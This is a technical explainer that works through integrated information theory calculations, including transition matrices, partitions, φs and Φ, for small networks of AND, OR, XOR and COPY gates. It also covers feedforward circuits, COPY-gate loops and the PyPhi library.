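# Worked examples of integrated information in small logic-gate networks

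## What is calculated and how a circuit is described

Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and his colleagues have developed integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, through four main versions. It holds that a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain one another as a whole, in a way that the same parts taken separately could not. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with properties that they take to belong to every conceivable experience: it exists for the one who has it, it is specific, it is unitary, it has definite borders, and it has an inner structure. They turn each property into a requirement on a physical system, and each requirement into a formula. In this theory, to exist physically is to have cause–effect power, the capacity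 to be affected and to produce effects. The formulas therefore require only the system's current state and a description of how every unit would respond to every state the system could be in. They do not take behaviour into account, so two devices that turn the same inputs into the same outputs can receive different scores. Proponents base much of their case against consciousness in digital computers on this point.

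A full description of that kind is easy to give for a few logic gates but infeasible for a brain. The number of states doubles with each added two-state unit, and the number of ways to divide the system also rises steeply, so the theory's worked examples are very small. Albantakis and colleagues call their example networks extremely simple and offer them as illustrations of the method. A review of the theory, *Integrated information theory* (2026), states that researchers use the algorithm to calculate or approximate certain quantities, and that the theory does not treat consciousness itself as a computation.

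### The four gates

A logic gate has one or more inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. Three of the gates that recur in the IIT literature take two inputs:

| First input | Second input | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth gate, COPY, outputs its single input unchanged. In an IIT analysis, each gate is a unit whose state is the gate's current output.

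The gates differ in how often an input affects the output. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever one input is 0, and an OR gate outputs 1 whenever one input is 1, so in those cases the other input has no effect. In an XOR gate, changing either input alone always changes the output. IIT scores a system in its current state, so an AND or OR gate can connect two units in one state and leave them effectively unconnected in another.

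### From a drawing to a transition probability matrix

Take a network of two units. A is a COPY gate that reads B. B is an OR gate that reads A and also its own previous output. If the state is written in the order AB, so that 01 means that A is 0 and B is 1, the truth tables give the following:

| State now | A next | B next | State next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
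| 10 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The same information with one column for each possible next state is the network's transition probability matrix, or TPM:

| State now | to 00 | to 01 | to 10 | to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Several assumptions stand behind such a table. Time runs in discrete steps, and all units update together, once per step. Given the present state of the whole network, each unit's next state is independent of the others', so that the probability of a joint outcome is a product:

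p(next state | present state) = p(next A | present state) × p(next B | present state)

Each row also records an intervention, in which the analyst sets the network to one of its states and notes what follows. Every row has the same weight, however often its state occurs when the circuit runs. No state leads to 10, for example, so someone who only watched the circuit would never see it after the first step, but its row still gets a weight of one quarter, like the others. Albantakis and colleagues defend the equal weights by arguing that the measure should describe what the system is for itself, which cannot depend on how often an observer finds it in each state.

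For ideal gates, every entry in the table is 0 or 1. Most of the networks in the 2023 paper use noisy threshold units, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The same formulas apply to both.

### Effect information and cause information

The calculation starts with how strongly the present state determines the next one. For a present state s and a possible next state e,

effect information = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

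The probability p(e | s) comes from the TPM. The unconstrained probability p(e) is the average of the column for e, with all present states weighted equally. The logarithm, which the paper calls informativeness, measures how far s raises the probability of e above chance. The factor in front of it, selectivity, lowers the result when s spreads its influence over several outcomes. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit, which is a bit weighted by a probability.

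In the two-unit network, state 00 leads to 00 with certainty, and none of the other three states does. The effect information is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 ibits. State 01 leads with equal certainty to 11, but so does state 11, which makes the unconstrained probability ½ and the effect information only 1 ibit. (These figures and the later ones for this network are hand calculations from the published formulas, not published values.)

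The cause side runs in the other direction, with one twist. For a possible previous state c,

cause information = p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

The logarithm still compares the forward probability that c produces s with the average of that probability over all previous states. Only the selectivity factor uses a backward probability, that c was the previous state given s. Bayes' rule with equal prior odds gives this factor by dividing p(s | c) by its sum over all possible previous states. State 01 has a single predecessor, 10, and its cause information is 2 ibits. State 11 has two predecessors, 01 and 11. Each is the cause with probability ½, so the cause information falls to ½ × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 0.5 ibits. Degeneracy, the convergence of several states on one, therefore reduces cause information through both the logarithm and the selectivity factor. It is common in AND and OR gates.

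The method then selects the possible previous state and the possible next state with the highest values. These are the system's cause state and effect state. For ideal gates the effect state is the state that follows. Previous states may tie for the cause state, as they do for 11, and the 2023 rule then selects the one with the most integrated information, a quantity defined in the next step. Two principles govern this and every later choice. To decide which of several candidates exists, IIT takes the maximum; in the paper's words, "what exists is what exists the most". To measure how unified something is, IIT takes the minimum, because a thing is only as unified as its weakest connection. Albantakis and colleagues offer both principles as good explanations and do not claim to prove them, so a reader who rejects either has reason to reject the numbers that depend on it.

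### Partitions and system integrated information

A system might have high cause and effect information and still be two separate systems. To test for this, the analyst divides it into parts and replaces some of the connections between them with random noise, which means averaging over the values the lost input could have had. A partition assigns every unit to exactly one of two or more parts and cuts each part's inputs, outputs or both. Each receiving unit gets its own independent noise.

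Albantakis and colleagues argue that a unit is part of a system only if it can both affect the rest of the system and respond to it. One-way cuts enforce this requirement. If signals can leave a group of units but never return, as in a feedforward network, the partition that cuts only the return path removes nothing, so the loss is zero and the whole system has no integrated information.

For any partition, let p′ stand for a probability after the cut. The two losses have the same form as before, with the cut system in the place of chance:

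effect loss = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p′(e | s) ]

cause loss = p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p′(s | c) ]

Here e and c are the effect and cause states already selected. Any negative value becomes zero, and the smaller of the two losses is the raw loss for that partition.

The next step is to find the partition that causes the least loss relative to its size. Cutting fewer connections tends to cause a smaller raw loss, so choosing the smallest raw loss would tend to select partitions that separate a single unit. IIT 4.0 therefore divides each raw loss by the number of connections that the partition could cut. To find this number, one multiplies the number of units in each part by the number of units whose inputs to that part are removed, then adds the results. A one-way cut gives 9 between two groups of three units and 5 between one unit and the other five. The number includes all possible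 connections, whether or not the circuit has a wire there, and equals the largest possible loss for any system of that size under that partition.

The partition with the lowest ratio is the minimum partition. The ratio is used only to select this partition. System integrated information, φs, is the loss across it before division.

If several partitions share the lowest ratio, φs is the largest of their raw losses. This tie rule sounds like a technicality, but for ideal gates it often settles the score. The two-unit network shows it at work:

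| State | Connections cut | Cause loss | Effect loss | Raw loss | Possible connections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | B to A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 | A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 | both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 | B to A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | A to B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

In state 00 all the ratios equal 1, so the cuts tie. The rule picks the cut through both connections, which gives a φs of 2 ibits. If it picked the cut with the smaller loss, φs would be 1 ibit. Albantakis and colleagues justify the rule by their principle of maximal existence, but one could as easily apply the principle of minimal existence and get 1 ibit. This matters in practice because a trace of noise in just one gate can break such a tie and abruptly change φs.

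With the same wires and gates, the circuit has a φs of 0 in state 01. B is already at 1, so its OR gate will output 1 again whatever A does, and noise on the wire from A to B has no effect on the next step. The same cut loses 1 ibit on the cause side, but φs is the minimum of the cause and effect values.

### The choice of the complex

So far the candidate system has been the whole network, but a full analysis considers every set of units, including single units. The set with the highest φs is a complex, which is the theory's candidate for a conscious entity. The analyst rules out every other set that shares a unit with it, then searches the remaining units for the next complex, repeating until no units are left. If overlapping sets tie for the highest φs, none of them has definite borders, so the analyst moves to the next best set that is unique.

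Units outside the candidate system become background conditions. The analyst holds them in their present state when assessing effects. When assessing causes, the analyst uses the present state of the whole network to infer which states these units could have been in one step earlier, and averages over those possibilities. This treatment of causes is new in the published version of the paper. In the preprint, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) held the background fixed for both causes and effects.

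The two-unit network in state 01 shows that the change can determine whether anything exists in the theory's sense. Only state 10 leads to 01, so A must have been 1 a step earlier. An OR gate with one input at 1 outputs 1 whatever its other input is, so when B alone is the candidate, its own earlier state made no difference and it scores zero. A alone has no connection to itself and also scores zero, and the pair fails for the reason already given, so there is no complex in this state under the published rules. Under the preprint's rule, A stays at 0 throughout, B repeats itself, and B alone is a complex of 1 ibit. The paper's first example, a network of three noisy units in state aBC (a lowercase letter marks a unit that is off), changed similarly. The φs of unit a alone fell from 0.06 in the preprint to 0.04 in the published version, while that of the whole network, which has no background,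 stayed at 0.13.

A single two-state unit can lose at most 1 ibit when noise replaces its connection to itself, because the noise can at most halve a probability. In state 00 the pair scores 2 ibits, more than either unit could alone, so the pair is the complex.

IIT also requires a search for the grain, meaning the choice of units and time step, that gives the highest φs. A unit could be a single gate, a group of gates or part of a gate, and the time step could be longer or shorter than one update. Calculations on small circuits seldom include this search and usually take one gate as the unit and one update as the time step.

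### Distinctions, relations and Φ

The value of φs determines which units form a complex. According to the theory, a second analysis, of the complex's internal structure, gives the amount and character of experience.

Each unit and each group of units in the complex, in its current state, is a possible mechanism. The analyst gives every other unit random values, so that only the mechanism's influence remains, and calculates the mechanism's cause and effect information over each set of units in the complex, called a purview. The analyst then makes cuts between mechanism and purview to test whether each result is irreducible, and keeps the cause purview and the effect purview with the most integrated information. The mechanism's integrated information, φd, is the smaller of the cause and effect values. If φd is above zero and the mechanism's cause and effect agree with the cause state and effect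 state of the whole system, the mechanism together with its cause and effect is a distinction.

Unit A of the two-unit network, in state 00, is an example. A copies B, so A = 0 fixes B's previous state at 0, and the cause value is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 ibit. A's effect is also on B. The OR gate outputs 0 half the time when A is 0 and B's input from itself is random, but only a quarter of the time when both inputs are random. The effect value is therefore ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 0.5 ibits. No other purview gives a higher cause or effect value, so A contributes a distinction with a φd of 0.5.

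Relations bind distinctions together. A set of distinctions is related if their causes or effects include the same units in the same state. For each distinction in the set one divides φd by the number of different units, in their states, that its cause and effect cover, and multiplies by the number of units in the overlap. The smallest result is the relation's own integrated information, φr. A single distinction can have a relation with itself, and A's does: its cause and its effect are both "B is 0", the overlap is one unit out of one, and φr is 0.5. Finally,

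Φ = sum of all φd + sum of all φr

No further partition enters at this stage.

A system can have more relations than units or distinctions. With n units, it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, and the limit for relations is 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, minus 1. Two units can have up to 3 distinctions and 7 relations, and three units up to 7 distinctions and 127 relations. Albantakis and colleagues (2023) report a lattice of six noisy units in state Abcdef with 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452 ibits. φs and Φ are separate measures, and a five-unit network in the same paper, in state ABcdE, has a φs of 1.1 and a Φ of 22.26 ibits.

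The same five units show why the table has to cover states that the circuit is not in. When unit E is off but in working order, it is still part of the system. The complex keeps all five units and all 23 of its distinctions, and Φ is only somewhat lower. If the analyst instead fixes E as off, so that it cannot turn on, the complex shrinks to the other four units and Φ falls to 3.35. The theory's proponents conclude that a silent but intact network could support an experience. This follows from the formulas, and it is among the consequences that people outside the theory find hardest to accept.

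### The older scale

Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi published the preceding version, IIT 3.0, in 2014. It also has a quantity called Φ, but defines it differently, and an appendix to the 2022 preprint by Albantakis and colleagues lists the differences between the versions. In IIT 3.0, the analyst first worked out the complete set of concepts, as distinctions were then called, and then cut the system and measured how far the set had changed. The measure was an extended form of the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, where the work increases with the amount of probability moved and the distance it moves. Only the concepts that the least harmful partition affected contributed to the result, and relations had no explicit place. The resulting Φ both identified the complex and gave the quantity of consciousness.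 IIT 4.0 uses φs for the first task and the new Φ for the second. The old Φ differs from φs because it compares whole structures, and from the new Φ because it is the loss under one cut rather than a total. A score of 2 under IIT 3.0 therefore cannot be compared with a score of 2 ibits under IIT 4.0, even to rank two circuits. A value can be interpreted only if the version of the theory and the state of the circuit are reported with it.

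### PyPhi

The calculation needs a computer for systems of more than two or three units, and most published values come from PyPhi, an open-source Python library. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) describe it as an up-to-date reference implementation of the theory's formalisms. Albantakis and colleagues used a development branch of PyPhi to compute all the examples in their 2023 paper.

The user supplies a TPM, a current state and, optionally, a connectivity matrix, which has a 1 in row i and column j if unit i feeds unit j. The documentation page PyPhi's *examples* includes a network of three gates in which A is the OR of B and C, B copies C, and C is the XOR of A and B. In state 100, the OR gate receives two zeros, the COPY gate receives a zero, and the XOR gate receives a one and a zero, so the next state is 001, which matches the page's table. The table's rows run 000, 100, 010,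 110 and so on, with the first unit changing fastest. This is the reverse of ordinary binary counting, so a user who enters a table in the usual order will analyse a different circuit. A shorter form of the TPM lists only each unit's next state or its probability of being 1. PyPhi's *Getting started* page uses that form for a three-unit system from the 2023 paper.

A published number can also depend on the version of PyPhi that produced it. According to a July 2026 copy of the project's repository page, the current packaged release is in the 1.x line and computes IIT 3.0, while the IIT 4.0 code is in a 2.0 line still under development. Someone who installs the package in the standard way and runs a circuit from the 2023 paper will therefore get an IIT 3.0 value. The page also uses Φ for the quantity that the 2023 paper calls φs, which comes from the least harmful partition. Users can change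 the settings for some of the theory's finer rules, including how PyPhi resolves ties between states and how it normalizes the φ of distinctions. For circuits of ideal gates, where ties are common, changing such a setting may change the result.

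## Two inputs feeding one gate

The smallest circuit that combines inputs has two units, X and Y, that both feed a gate Z. No wire runs back from Z, and none joins X to Y. X and Y must therefore get their inputs from outside the circuit, and the calculations below assume that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the next step, whatever state the circuit is in. Figures without a named source are hand calculations from the formulas of IIT 4.0. X and Y together can have an effect on Z that neither has alone, yet the circuit as a whole has a φs of 0 for every type of gate and in every state.

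### The effect of one input

*Mechanism Integrated Information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) sets out the framework for finding irreducible mechanisms, which IIT 4.0 uses with some changes. To measure what X alone does to Z, the analyst gives Y random values and applies the effect-information formula. Giving both inputs random values yields the chance probability of each output, p(z). With one unit on each side, there is only one connection to cut, so the integrated effect information equals the effect information.

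An AND gate outputs 1 for one of the four possible input pairs, so by chance Z is 1 with probability ¼ and 0 with probability ¾. If X is 0, Z must be 0, and the value is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¾) = log₂(4/3), about 0.415 ibits. If X is 1, Z equals Y, which is random, so each output has probability ½. Output 1 is then twice as likely as it is by chance, and its value is ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 0.5 ibits. The probability of output 0 falls from ¾ to ½, which makes its logarithm negative, so the analyst keeps output 1.

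| Gate | X | Output Z that X favours | Its probability given X | Its probability by chance | Effect information (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY (X only) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| COPY (X only) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | ¾ | 0.415 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | ½ | ¼ | 0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | ½ | ¼ | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ | 0.415 |
| XOR | 0 or 1 | neither | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The OR values are the AND values with 0 and 1 swapped. For XOR, half of Y's values give an output of 1 whatever X is, so knowing X does not change the odds of that output, and the logarithm is zero.

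An AND input scores more at 1 than at 0, even though only a 0 settles the output. An input of 1 doubles the probability that the output is 1, from ¼ to ½, while an input of 0 raises the probability that the output is 0 from ¾ to 1.

The zero for XOR depends on randomising Y. In a running circuit Y has a definite value, and flipping X always flips Z. If the analyst held Y at that value, X would score a full ibit. When Albantakis and colleagues cut a system to find φs, they randomise only the inputs that cross the cut and keep the others at their present values. A single wire into an XOR gate can therefore score zero when measured as a mechanism's effect and still affect the system's score.

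### The effect of both inputs together

X and Y together determine the output of an ideal gate, so the pair's effect information is log₂(1 ÷ p(z)). For an AND gate with both inputs at 1, this is log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. A gate with only two possible outputs can receive 2 ibits because the measure depends on how unlikely the output was, and an AND gate outputs 1 only one time in four. With any other input pair, the output is 0 and the value is 0.415 ibits. For an XOR gate, the value is always 1 ibit.

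The analyst then tests whether the effect belongs to the pair by putting noise on X's line, on Y's line or on both. The rule for choosing the minimum partition is the same as for systems. If some cut leaves the effect unchanged, the pair has no effect of its own.

When an AND gate has inputs X = 1 and Y = 0, cutting X's line (replacing its signal with noise) doesn't change the output, because Y alone forces it to 0. The pair therefore reduces to a single 0 input. When both inputs are 0, either line can be cut without changing the output. When both are 1, cutting one line lowers the probability of output 1 from 1 to ½, a loss of 1 ibit, and cutting both lowers it to ¼, a loss of 2 ibits.

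| Gate | XY | Z next | Pair's effect information | Least loss from cutting one line | Loss from cutting both | Groups with an effect of their own that agrees with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 00 | 0 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 | X, Y |
| AND | 01 or 10 | 0 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 | the input at 0 |
| AND | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | X, Y, XY |
| OR | 00 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | X, Y, XY |
| OR | 01 or 10 | 1 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 | the input at 1 |
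| OR | 11 | 1 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 | X, Y |
| XOR | any | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | XY |

For XOR, the pair of inputs is irreducible in every state. Noise on one line already makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so noise on the second line has no further effect. Cutting both lines therefore gives the lowest loss per line, and the pair's integrated effect information is 1 ibit.

For AND in state 11, the pair's integrated effect information is either 1 or 2 ibits, depending on how one breaks a tie between two cuts. One cut removes 1 ibit of a possible 1 and the other removes 2 of a possible 2, so their ratios are equal. The 2022 preprint by Albantakis and colleagues gives a rule for ties between cuts through a system, but none for ties between cuts through a mechanism. The pair is irreducible in both cases.

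The last column of the table leaves out some effects that the first table includes. When an AND gate has X at 1 and Y at 0, X alone makes an output of 1 more likely, but the output will be 0. X's effect is therefore left out because it doesn't match the effect state of the whole system, and only Y's remains.

With three inputs, the gates differ more sharply. If all three inputs of an AND gate are 1, there are seven irreducible effects, one for each input, each pair and the full group. If all three are 0, only the single inputs have irreducible effects, each of log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 ibits. In a three-input XOR gate, only the full group has an irreducible effect, whatever the state, because noise on any one input makes the output random.

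Whether two inputs have a joint effect depends on the wiring as well as the gate. If X and Y each feed a separate COPY gate, the pair has no joint effect, because X and its target can be separated from Y and its target without cutting a wire. *PyPhi* gives a general proof for IIT 3.0 that a mechanism is reducible over a purview whenever the wires between them fall into two unconnected blocks, whatever the gates do.

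### Why the whole circuit scores zero

A distinction needs both a cause and an effect. X and Y receive no input from inside the circuit, so the circuit's previous state does not affect the probability of their present values, and their cause information is log₂ 1 = 0.

Unlike its inputs, Z has causes within the circuit but feeds nothing, so its effect information is zero. If Z is an AND gate and outputs 1, both inputs must have been 1, and this cause has a value of 2 ibits. If it outputs 0, three input pairs could have produced the result. The cause with the highest value is then a single input at 0, which has a value of ⅔ × log₂(4/3), or about 0.28 ibits. If Z is an XOR gate, its output always has two possible causes, each with a value of ½ × log₂ 2 = 0.5 ibits.

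Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, explain why the smaller of the two values should count. An outside observer can learn something about what X and Y were doing from the state of Z, but that information is unavailable to the circuit because nothing in it responds to Z. Similarly, an observer can use X to predict Z, but nothing in the circuit can influence X.

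The pair XY fails as a mechanism for the same reason that X and Y each fail alone. The other three groups, XZ, YZ and XYZ, each contain Z and at least one input. Separating Z from the inputs changes nothing on the cause side, because the inputs have no cause. So none of the seven possible mechanisms yields a distinction.

The result for φs comes from one partition. Put X and Y in one part and Z in the other, and cut only the connections that run from Z to X and Y. A circuit of this size could have two such connections. *System Integrated Information* (2022) includes a theorem that bounds the loss across any given partition, and here the bound is 2 ibits. The actual loss is zero, because neither connection exists:

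- The cut leaves every unit's response to its inputs as it was, so every entry in the transition probability matrix stays the same.
- The probabilities after the cut equal those before it, and both the cause loss and the effect loss contain the factor log₂ 1 = 0.
- The ratio is 0 ÷ 2 = 0. Since the method sets negative losses to zero, no partition can have a lower ratio.
- Any other partition with a ratio of 0 must also have a raw loss of 0, so the tie rule cannot raise the score.

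The argument holds whatever kind of gate Z is, whatever state the circuit is in and however the outside world drives X and Y. It also holds for noisy gates.

### Chains, trees and layered networks

Oizumi and colleagues extend the result to larger networks by removing their outer layers. They start with a photodiode made of a detector, which responds to light, and an output unit, which responds to the detector. The detector has no cause inside the device and the output unit has no effect inside it, so the two do not form a complex. In a larger network without loops, wherever an observer draws the borders, the first layer takes its state entirely from outside and the last layer affects nothing inside, so neither can belong to a complex. If the observer redraws the borders to exclude these layers, the same is true of the next first and last layers.

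In a chain of five COPY gates, the first round removes the two end gates and the second removes the next two. The remaining middle gate scores zero on its own because it does not take its own output as input. In a tree of seven two-input AND gates, which outputs 1 only when all eight inputs are 1, the first round removes the eight inputs and the final gate, and the second removes the two layers between them.

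Some networks have no outer layer to remove, but signals still travel only one way between two of their parts. An example is a loop of units that feeds a second loop and gets nothing back, where every unit has a cause and an effect inside the network. A theorem also covers this case. Albantakis and colleagues state that φs is 0 unless the system is strongly connected, meaning that every unit can reach every other by following the arrows.

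Suppose that unit a cannot reach unit b. Let the first part contain a and every unit it can reach, and let the second contain the rest, including b. No wire runs from the first part to the second, because a could reach the unit at the end of such a wire, and that unit would then belong to the first part. Cutting the connections from the first part to the second removes nothing, so φs is 0 by the steps above.

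The theorem also holds for the Φ of IIT 3.0, because an unchanged transition probability matrix gives an unchanged set of concepts, and the distance between two identical sets is zero. An appendix to *PyPhi* gives a similar proof with a small error. It groups units by whether they receive a direct wire from a chosen part of the network, when it should group them by whether that part can reach them, directly or through other units. In a chain of three units, grouping by direct wires leaves the wire from the second unit to the third crossing the cut. The proof above avoids this by grouping units by reachability.

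The wiring diagram alone determines Φ for a feedforward network of any size, which is one of the few exact results available for large systems. *PyPhi* puts the practical limit of a full IIT 3.0 analysis at about 10 to 12 units. On 32 processor cores, analyzing rings of three, five and seven noisy majority gates took about 1 second, 16 seconds and 2.75 hours, respectively.

The network's integrated information remains zero under later changes to the formula. A variant in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) retains one-way cuts and defines a system's integrated information as the minimum of the integrated cause and effect values and two further quantities, intrinsic differentiation and intrinsic specification. The two additions cannot raise the minimum above zero. The 2008 version of the theory, however, evaluated only causes and gave feedforward networks positive values.

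Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, present the result as a prediction that feedforward networks, "even complex ones", are not conscious. The prediction also covers feedforward networks designed to copy the behaviour of a recurrent circuit.

### The objection that an AND gate combines information

An AND gate combines information, because its output depends on both inputs. An observer who sees an output of 1 can infer that both inputs are 1, which neither input alone would show. It seems strange for a theory of integrated information to give the gate a score of zero.

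The formulas reflect this combination. When both inputs are 1, the pair has an irreducible effect of at least 1 ibit, and an output of 1 has a cause of 2 ibits. But IIT also requires anything with a joint effect to have a joint cause. Oizumi and colleagues illustrate the requirement with two units, A and B, that read the same inputs. A is on when an even number of those inputs is on, and B is on when most of them are. If A and B are both on, every input must have been on, which can't be inferred from either unit alone. When A and B also feed an AND gate, the pair has an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect, so it exists as a mechanism. It stops being one if A and B feed separate targets, because the pair loses its joint effect, or if they keep the AND gate but read separate inputs, because it loses its joint cause. Neither X nor Y has even an individual cause in the circuit, so that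 pair has no joint cause either.

For whole systems, the same paper distinguishes strong integration, in which every part both affects the rest and responds to it, from weak integration, in which some influence runs only one way. It uses a company's executive board as an analogy. An employee who transcribes recordings of the board's meetings depends on what the board says, but if he cannot give feedback, the board cannot know that he exists, and he is not an integral part of it. An employee who prints the agenda is not an integral part either if the board cannot respond to him. In the circuit, Z is like the transcriber, and X and Y are like the employee who prints the agenda.

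The analogy makes the requirement easy to understand, but it does not establish that experience needs strong integration. The AND circuit's φs is zero because one-way cuts are allowed, not because the gate fails to combine its inputs. If only two-way cuts were allowed, the cut with the lowest ratio when all three units are at 1 would separate one input, say X, from the other two units. This cut would reduce the probability that Z outputs 1 from 1 to ½, for an effect loss of ¼ × log₂ 2 = 0.25 ibits. (The factor is ¼ because X and Y are coin tosses, so any complete next state has at most that probability.) The cause loss would be 0.5 ibits, and the circuit would have a φs of 0.25 ibits.

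Proponents justify one-way cuts by their view that a thing exists only if it can both act on something else and be affected by it. Albantakis and colleagues contrast this with a passage in Plato's *Sophist*, which grants real existence to anything that can do either, so X and Z would each qualify.

Oizumi and colleagues claim that the need for two-way interaction follows directly from the axiom that experience is integrated. But that axiom is about experience, and the requirement on physical systems is one of the theory's postulates, which the same paper defines as unproven assumptions. Tononi and Koch acknowledge that no one has yet proved that the axioms lead to a unique set of postulates. The zero for feedforward networks is therefore a theorem within IIT, and it is evidence about consciousness only to the extent that we have reason to accept the postulate of strong integration.

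### What a zero for the whole leaves open

A φs of 0 for X, Y and Z means that these three units together do not form a complex, but it does not determine the φs of any smaller or larger set. Suppose X holds its value by copying its own output instead of following a coin flip. The whole circuit still has a φs of 0, because Z still feeds nothing, but X alone now has a φs of 1 ibit and is a complex. The preprint by Albantakis and colleagues includes a six-unit network with four single-unit complexes, which they call monads, and one complex of two units. IIT 3.0 did not allow single-unit complexes because it held that a single element cannot be partitioned.

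Larger parts of a network can also be complexes when the whole is not. When one loop feeds another and gets nothing back, the whole has a φs of 0, but each loop may be a complex. Units outside every complex can still make a difference. In one network described by Oizumi and colleagues, two units in a feedforward chain belong to no complex but serve as background conditions for the units that do.

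The zero also applies only at the chosen grain. Tononi and Koch note that a logic gate is, strictly speaking, a macro-element made of smaller elements such as molecules. Those smaller elements may influence one another in both directions even when the gates do not. In IIT 4.0, a group of them counts as one unit only if its integrated information exceeds that of each of its subsets. When we draw one symbol per gate, we assume that real gates pass this test.

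A single added wire can also change the result. Suppose X copies Z, Z remains an AND gate that reads X and Y, and Y copies itself. Only Y affects Y, so by the theorem, Y cannot belong to any complex with the other two. X and Z now form a loop. If Y is 0, Z will output 0 whatever X does, and the pair has a φs of 0. If Y is 1, Z copies X, and the pair behaves as two COPY gates in a ring.

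## Loops made of COPY gates

Two COPY gates in a ring are the smallest loop between separate units. Unit A copies B and B copies A, so they swap values at every step. State 10, in which A is 1 and B is 0, leads to 01, which leads back to 10. States 00 and 11 never change. Every state has exactly one predecessor and one successor, which keeps the IIT 4.0 calculation short. Figures in this section without a named source are hand calculations from the 2023 formulas.

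### The pair in state 10

State 10 leads to 01 with probability 1. By chance, 01 has a probability of ¼, so the effect information is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 ibits. The only possible previous state is also 01, and the cause information is 2 ibits as well.

If noise replaces the wire from B to A, A's next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the probability of reaching 01 falls from 1 to ½. Noise on the wire from A to B does the same to B, and noise on both lowers the probability to ¼. The last column of the table gives the results of the same test when the wire from A to B is removed and B receives random bits from outside.

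| Connections cut | Possible connections | Probability of 01 after the cut | Raw loss, full loop | Ratio, full loop | Raw loss, wire from A to B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | ¼ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the full loop, all three ratios equal 1, so the tie rule selects the largest raw loss, and φs is 2 ibits. Neither unit receives its own output as input, so each has a φs of 0 on its own, and the pair is a complex. Without the wire from A to B, one of the cuts causes no loss, so φs is 0.

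The score of 2 depends on the gates being equally reliable. If A's gate errs once in a hundred steps and B's never errs, the cut through A's input alone has the lowest ratio, and φs drops to 0.98.

Each unit contributes one distinction to Φ. A is 1, so B was 1 a step ago and will be 1 a step from now. Noise would halve the probability of each, which gives A's distinction a φd of 1 ibit. Its cause and effect are both "B is 1", so they overlap completely and form a relation of 1 ibit. B's cause and effect are both "A is 0", and they contribute the same amounts. The two distinctions concern different units, so no relation joins them, and the pair AB has no irreducible cause or effect because its two wires run separately. The two distinctions and two relations give Φ = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 ibits.

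McQueen, Durham and Müller (2026), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, use this pair, which they call a feedback dyad, as the simplest test case for a proposal that consciousness causes quantum states to collapse. They reach the same total, a Φ of 4 from two distinctions and two relations, in all four states. In their reading of IIT 4.0, the four states also have the same structure, so the pair would have one unchanging experience even while its units swap values. The version of IIT 3.0 used in the collapse proposal assigns a different experience to each state.

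Their IIT 3.0 figures are less consistent. They give the pair's Φ as 1 in one passage and 2 in another. The 2014 formulas give 1 because each unit has a concept with a value of 0.5, a one-way cut destroys both concepts, and each lies at a distance of 1 from a concept that constrains nothing. The formulas would give 2 if each concept had a value of 1, as they assume in the second passage.

### The six-unit ring

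Albantakis and colleagues analyze a longer loop in which each of six units copies the one before it. The units are noisy, and with the paper's settings each takes its predecessor's value with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.982. In state Abcdef, where only A is on, the published φs is 1.74 ibits, and the whole loop is a complex.

The figure can be rebuilt by hand:

- The likeliest next state has B on and the rest off. All six units must copy correctly, so its probability is 0.982⁶, or about 0.897.
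- Noise on one wire replaces a factor of 0.982 with 0.5. Each cut wire therefore adds log₂(0.982 ÷ 0.5), about 0.974, to the logarithm in the loss.
- The ring is weakest where a partition divides it into two arcs of three units. A one-way cut then removes one wire out of 9 possible connections, and a two-way cut removes two out of 18. Separating a single unit removes one out of 5, and three arcs of two units lose three out of 24, so both of these have higher ratios.
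- The lowest ratio belongs to cuts through one wire and cuts through two, and the tie rule selects two.

φs = 0.982⁶ × 2 × log₂(0.982 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 1.75 ibits

The unrounded result is 1.747, consistent with the published value. The cause side gives the same number because a noisy copy and its source are equally informative about each other.

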